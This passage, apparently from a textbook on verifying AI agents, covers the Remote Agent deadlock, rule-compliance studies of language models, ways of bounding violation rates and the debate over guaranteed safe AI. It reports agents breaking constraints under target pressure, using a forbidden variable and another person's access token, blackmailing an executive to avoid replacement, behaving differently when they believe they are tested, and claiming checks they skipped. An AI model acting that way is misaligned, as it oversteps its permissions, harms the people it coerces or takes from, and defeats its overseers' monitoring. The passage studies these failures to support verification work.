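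Two processes were waiting for each other, a failure that takes only four steps to produce. Each was supposed to wake the other by signalling an event. In outline, the first process checked the event counter and, if it hadn't changed, waited for event 1. It then noted the new count and signalled event 2.

1. The first process finds the counter unchanged and decides to wait.
2. Before it begins to wait, the second process signals event 1. The counter goes up, but nobody is waiting yet, so the signal wakes no one.
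3. The first process starts to wait for event 1.
4. The second process waits for event 2, which only the first can signal.

This is the daemon's error again, in another part of the executive.

The team found the cause the same day and ran a new six-hour scenario that Friday, which met the remaining objectives. The team also wrote a correction, but the mission did not send it to the spacecraft because the team had not tested it enough and the fault was very unlikely to recur.

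Meanwhile, the verification group at NASA's Ames Research Center challenged itself to find the error without being told where it was. The group received the code on Friday, knowing that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. Some members read the code and extracted about 700 suspicious lines, which they gave to colleagues on Saturday without saying what they suspected. By Sunday morning the colleagues had a small Java version, and Java PathFinder, which then translated Java into Promela for Spin, reported the deadlock. The exercise was not entirely blind, because members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997, which narrowed the search considerably.

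Tests on the ground had uncovered between 100 and 200 other bugs over 18 months. Nicola Muscettola, of the experiment team, told the journalist John McHale that they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing this error. It appears only if a signal arrives in a tiny interval, and the timing depends on the operating system and on what else the computer is doing. A model checker can find the error without reproducing that timing, because it tries every order in which the processes can take their steps.

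Model checking had missed it for other reasons. Havelund and colleagues explain that the 1997 check was meant to evaluate the method, so the group had neither the task nor the resources to check the whole executive. Programmers also wrote the faulty code after that check had ended. The 1997 results were correct for the code they covered but could not apply to later code, and knowing about the daemon's error did not stop someone from making it again elsewhere.

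The small Java version also shows that a simplification can alter behaviour. To limit the number of states, it counts events only up to two and then restarts at zero. If exactly three events arrive between two comparisons, the counter looks unchanged, and the process in the Java version goes to sleep when the real one would not. The deadlock they found did not depend on this, but a different one might have. The group later built a tool that replaces the counters with facts such as "the two counts are equal" and uses a theorem prover to ensure that the simplified program covers everything the original can do.

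### Rules that a language model only reads

Remote Agent's code determined what the agent did, even when the result surprised its programmers. A language model has no such code for its rules. An airline's policy is part of the text the model receives, and each sentence of the policy changes the probabilities of what the model writes next, so Smith's second condition holds only to some degree. In He and colleagues' ablation, most of the violations remained with a verified plan in the prompt until a monitor began to block calls.

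Developers publish rules for their models too. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 language models from six developers against more than 100 statements from these rules. A program wrote prompts to test each statement, collected the models' replies, and had the developers' language models judge whether the replies complied. This standard is lenient, since a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when the developer's own model is the judge. The study still found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Some of the gap may come from misjudged replies, but a judge that shares its developer's blind spots could also miss violations.

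A model can also reason correctly and then do something else. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Gemma 2 27B a game with several buttons that pay out at different, unknown rates. A good player has to try buttons it knows little about. The prompt described a standard method for this, in which the player adds a bonus to each button's average payout, with larger bonuses for buttons it has pressed less often, and then presses the button with the highest total. The model had to write out the calculation before choosing.

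The written calculation was correct in 87% of cases, but when it was correct, the model pressed the button indicated by the calculation only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. A checker that examined only the written reasoning would have approved most of these steps, although fewer than one in five combined a correct calculation with the matching action. Gemma 2 is a small model from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents, but the method of scoring the reasoning and the action separately still applies.

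Pressure to meet a target can also lead agents to break rules they recognise. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which an agent works towards a performance figure and can reach it more easily by breaking an ethical, legal or safety constraint. Each scenario has one version that orders the agent to hit the figure and one that only rewards doing so. Across twelve language models, the rate of violations ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%. When the researchers later asked the models to assess the agents' actions, the models often recognised the violations as unethical. An agent's answer about whether an action is permitted therefore may not predict what it does under pressure to meet a target.

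Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes two such cases from inside the company. In one, an agent could not finish a task in the required way without setting a configuration variable whose name warned that anyone who used it for another purpose would be fired. The agent set it anyway. In the other, the agent had no credentials for the code-hosting service GitHub, so it used an access token it had found and knew belonged to someone else. A proof that the agent's instructions forbid such actions would not have prevented either one, but a monitor could have blocked both if somebody had written rules about protected variables and other people's credentials.

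### Measuring the gap

An operator who has recorded an agent's tool calls can check each rule against the records, as a monitor does during the run. For example, the operator can check the airline's rule that the agent may cancel a reservation only after No-Flown has confirmed that the customer has not yet flown.

| Run | Calls, in order | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get-Resv, No-Flown (true), Cancel-Resv | obeyed |
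| 2 | Get-Resv, Cancel-Resv | violated |
| 3 | Get-Resv | the rule did not apply |

The agent broke the rule in one of three runs, but it could have broken it in only two of them, so one in two is the more informative rate. Similarly, if 10,000 recorded runs contain only 30 cancellations and no violations, the evidence that the agent follows the rule comes from those 30 cases. The records should come from the tools rather than the agent's own summary, because an agent may report making a check that it skipped.

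When a proof concerns a transition system, the operator can also use conformance testing, in which a program checks whether each recorded step matches a step in the transition system. Suppose the cave agent tries to walk forward from [2,1] but stays where it is because the floor is slippery. The agent has broken no rule, but a transition system in which Forward always succeeds has no such step, so its certificate does not cover this run. The test can reveal a wrong premise before it leads to an accident, but it can't confirm that the transition system is complete, because the next run may contain a step that nobody has seen.

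A third test addresses Smith's second condition directly. The operator gives the agent the same tasks with and without the rule. If the agent breaks the rule in 12 of 100 runs without it and in 11 of 100 with it, the rule has no detectable influence, even if it accurately describes what the agent does in the other runs. If the number falls to zero, the rule clearly matters, but the operator still has to find out how rare violations have become.

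A short calculation gives an upper limit. Let p be the probability that a run contains a violation. If the runs are independent, the probability that n runs contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 runs, p is 0.99%. If the violation rate were higher, there would have been a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. An agent that handles 5,000 requests a day could therefore pass this test and still break the rule about 50 times a day.

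| Violations observed | Runs | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 300 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 300 | 2.6% |
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% |

To support a limit of one in a million, a tester would need about three million clean runs.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but in test suites they often aren't. Three hundred runs may consist of 30 tasks with ten attempts each. If an agent either always or never breaks the rule on a given task, the repeated attempts add no information, and the limit is 9.5%, not 1%.

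It also assumes that future runs resemble the tested ones. Remote Agent's 3,000 clean runs would put the limit on the failure rate at 0.1% per run, yet the agent deadlocked on its first day in control of the spacecraft. A difference in timing between flight and ground is a more likely explanation than very bad luck. Havelund and colleagues report that nobody had anticipated the conditions under which the deadlock occurred.

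A language model may behave differently in a test than in real work. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. A model's statements about its situation may not reveal what drives its choice, but the difference is a good reason not to apply a rate from obvious tests to real work. The limit also does not apply to attackers, who will look for the one input in a million that makes the agent fail and then send it every time.

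### Guaranteed safe AI and the missing world model

If testing can never rule out rare or deliberately provoked failures, one response is to demand proofs after all, and to include the agent's surroundings in them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A system in their sense has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the agent's actions affect what lies outside it. (This is "model" in the engineer's sense, a description of the world, and not a single assignment of true or false.)
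- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate that the agent meets the specification in that world model.

The certificate can be probabilistic. For example, it could guarantee that, in every world the description allows, the agent stays within the specification with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small risk that society is willing to accept. Supporters compare this with aviation and nuclear power, where engineers must justify a numerical limit on risk before anyone uses the system. They also point out that a proof covers situations no tester thought of, and that it does not depend on how the agent behaves when it believes someone is watching.

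Most of the dispute concerns the world model. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs are about symbols, and that for the dangers people worry about most, nobody has rules or measurements precise enough to connect those symbols to the world. To prove that a new molecule will harm no one, for example, a verifier would need an accurate description of human bodies. Because of the same difficulty, *Verifying autonomous systems* recommends checking an agent's choices rather than their results. This check does not establish whether the agent's beliefs are true.

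Defenders reply that a description can be imprecise and still be safe to use. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for one that represents its own uncertainty, including uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. In the slippery cave, the designer only had to allow for both outcomes of every step, without knowing the floor's friction, because a plan that is safe under both is safe on the real floor.

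This works only while the list of possible outcomes stays short. If a cautious designer also allows for any square to collapse at any moment, the description is even less likely to omit something, but every plan can fail under it, even standing still, so the verifier will approve none. The designer has to leave some possibilities out, and can judge which omissions are safe only by knowing about real caves.

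A second reply is to limit what the agent can do so that its surroundings are easy to describe. If an agent can affect the world only by proposing train timetables, the description has to cover trains and tracks but not human bodies. Operators can also compare observations with the description while the agent runs, and hand control to a simpler system as soon as the two don't match. The simpler system must also be safe in the situation nobody foresaw. Just stopping is often safe enough for an agent that makes bookings, but not for one that flies an aircraft.

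The 2026 systems that come closest to the proposal model only a very small part of the world. Soteria's model consists of its tool contracts, and AWS's Greenlight covers only tool calls and access to resources. Neither describes the customer, the weather or what a recipient does with an email. Dickson's objection therefore still applies to an agent that can act freely in the physical world. It is much weaker where engineers built the agent's surroundings and can say exactly what each action does, as with a database, an access policy or a payment system.
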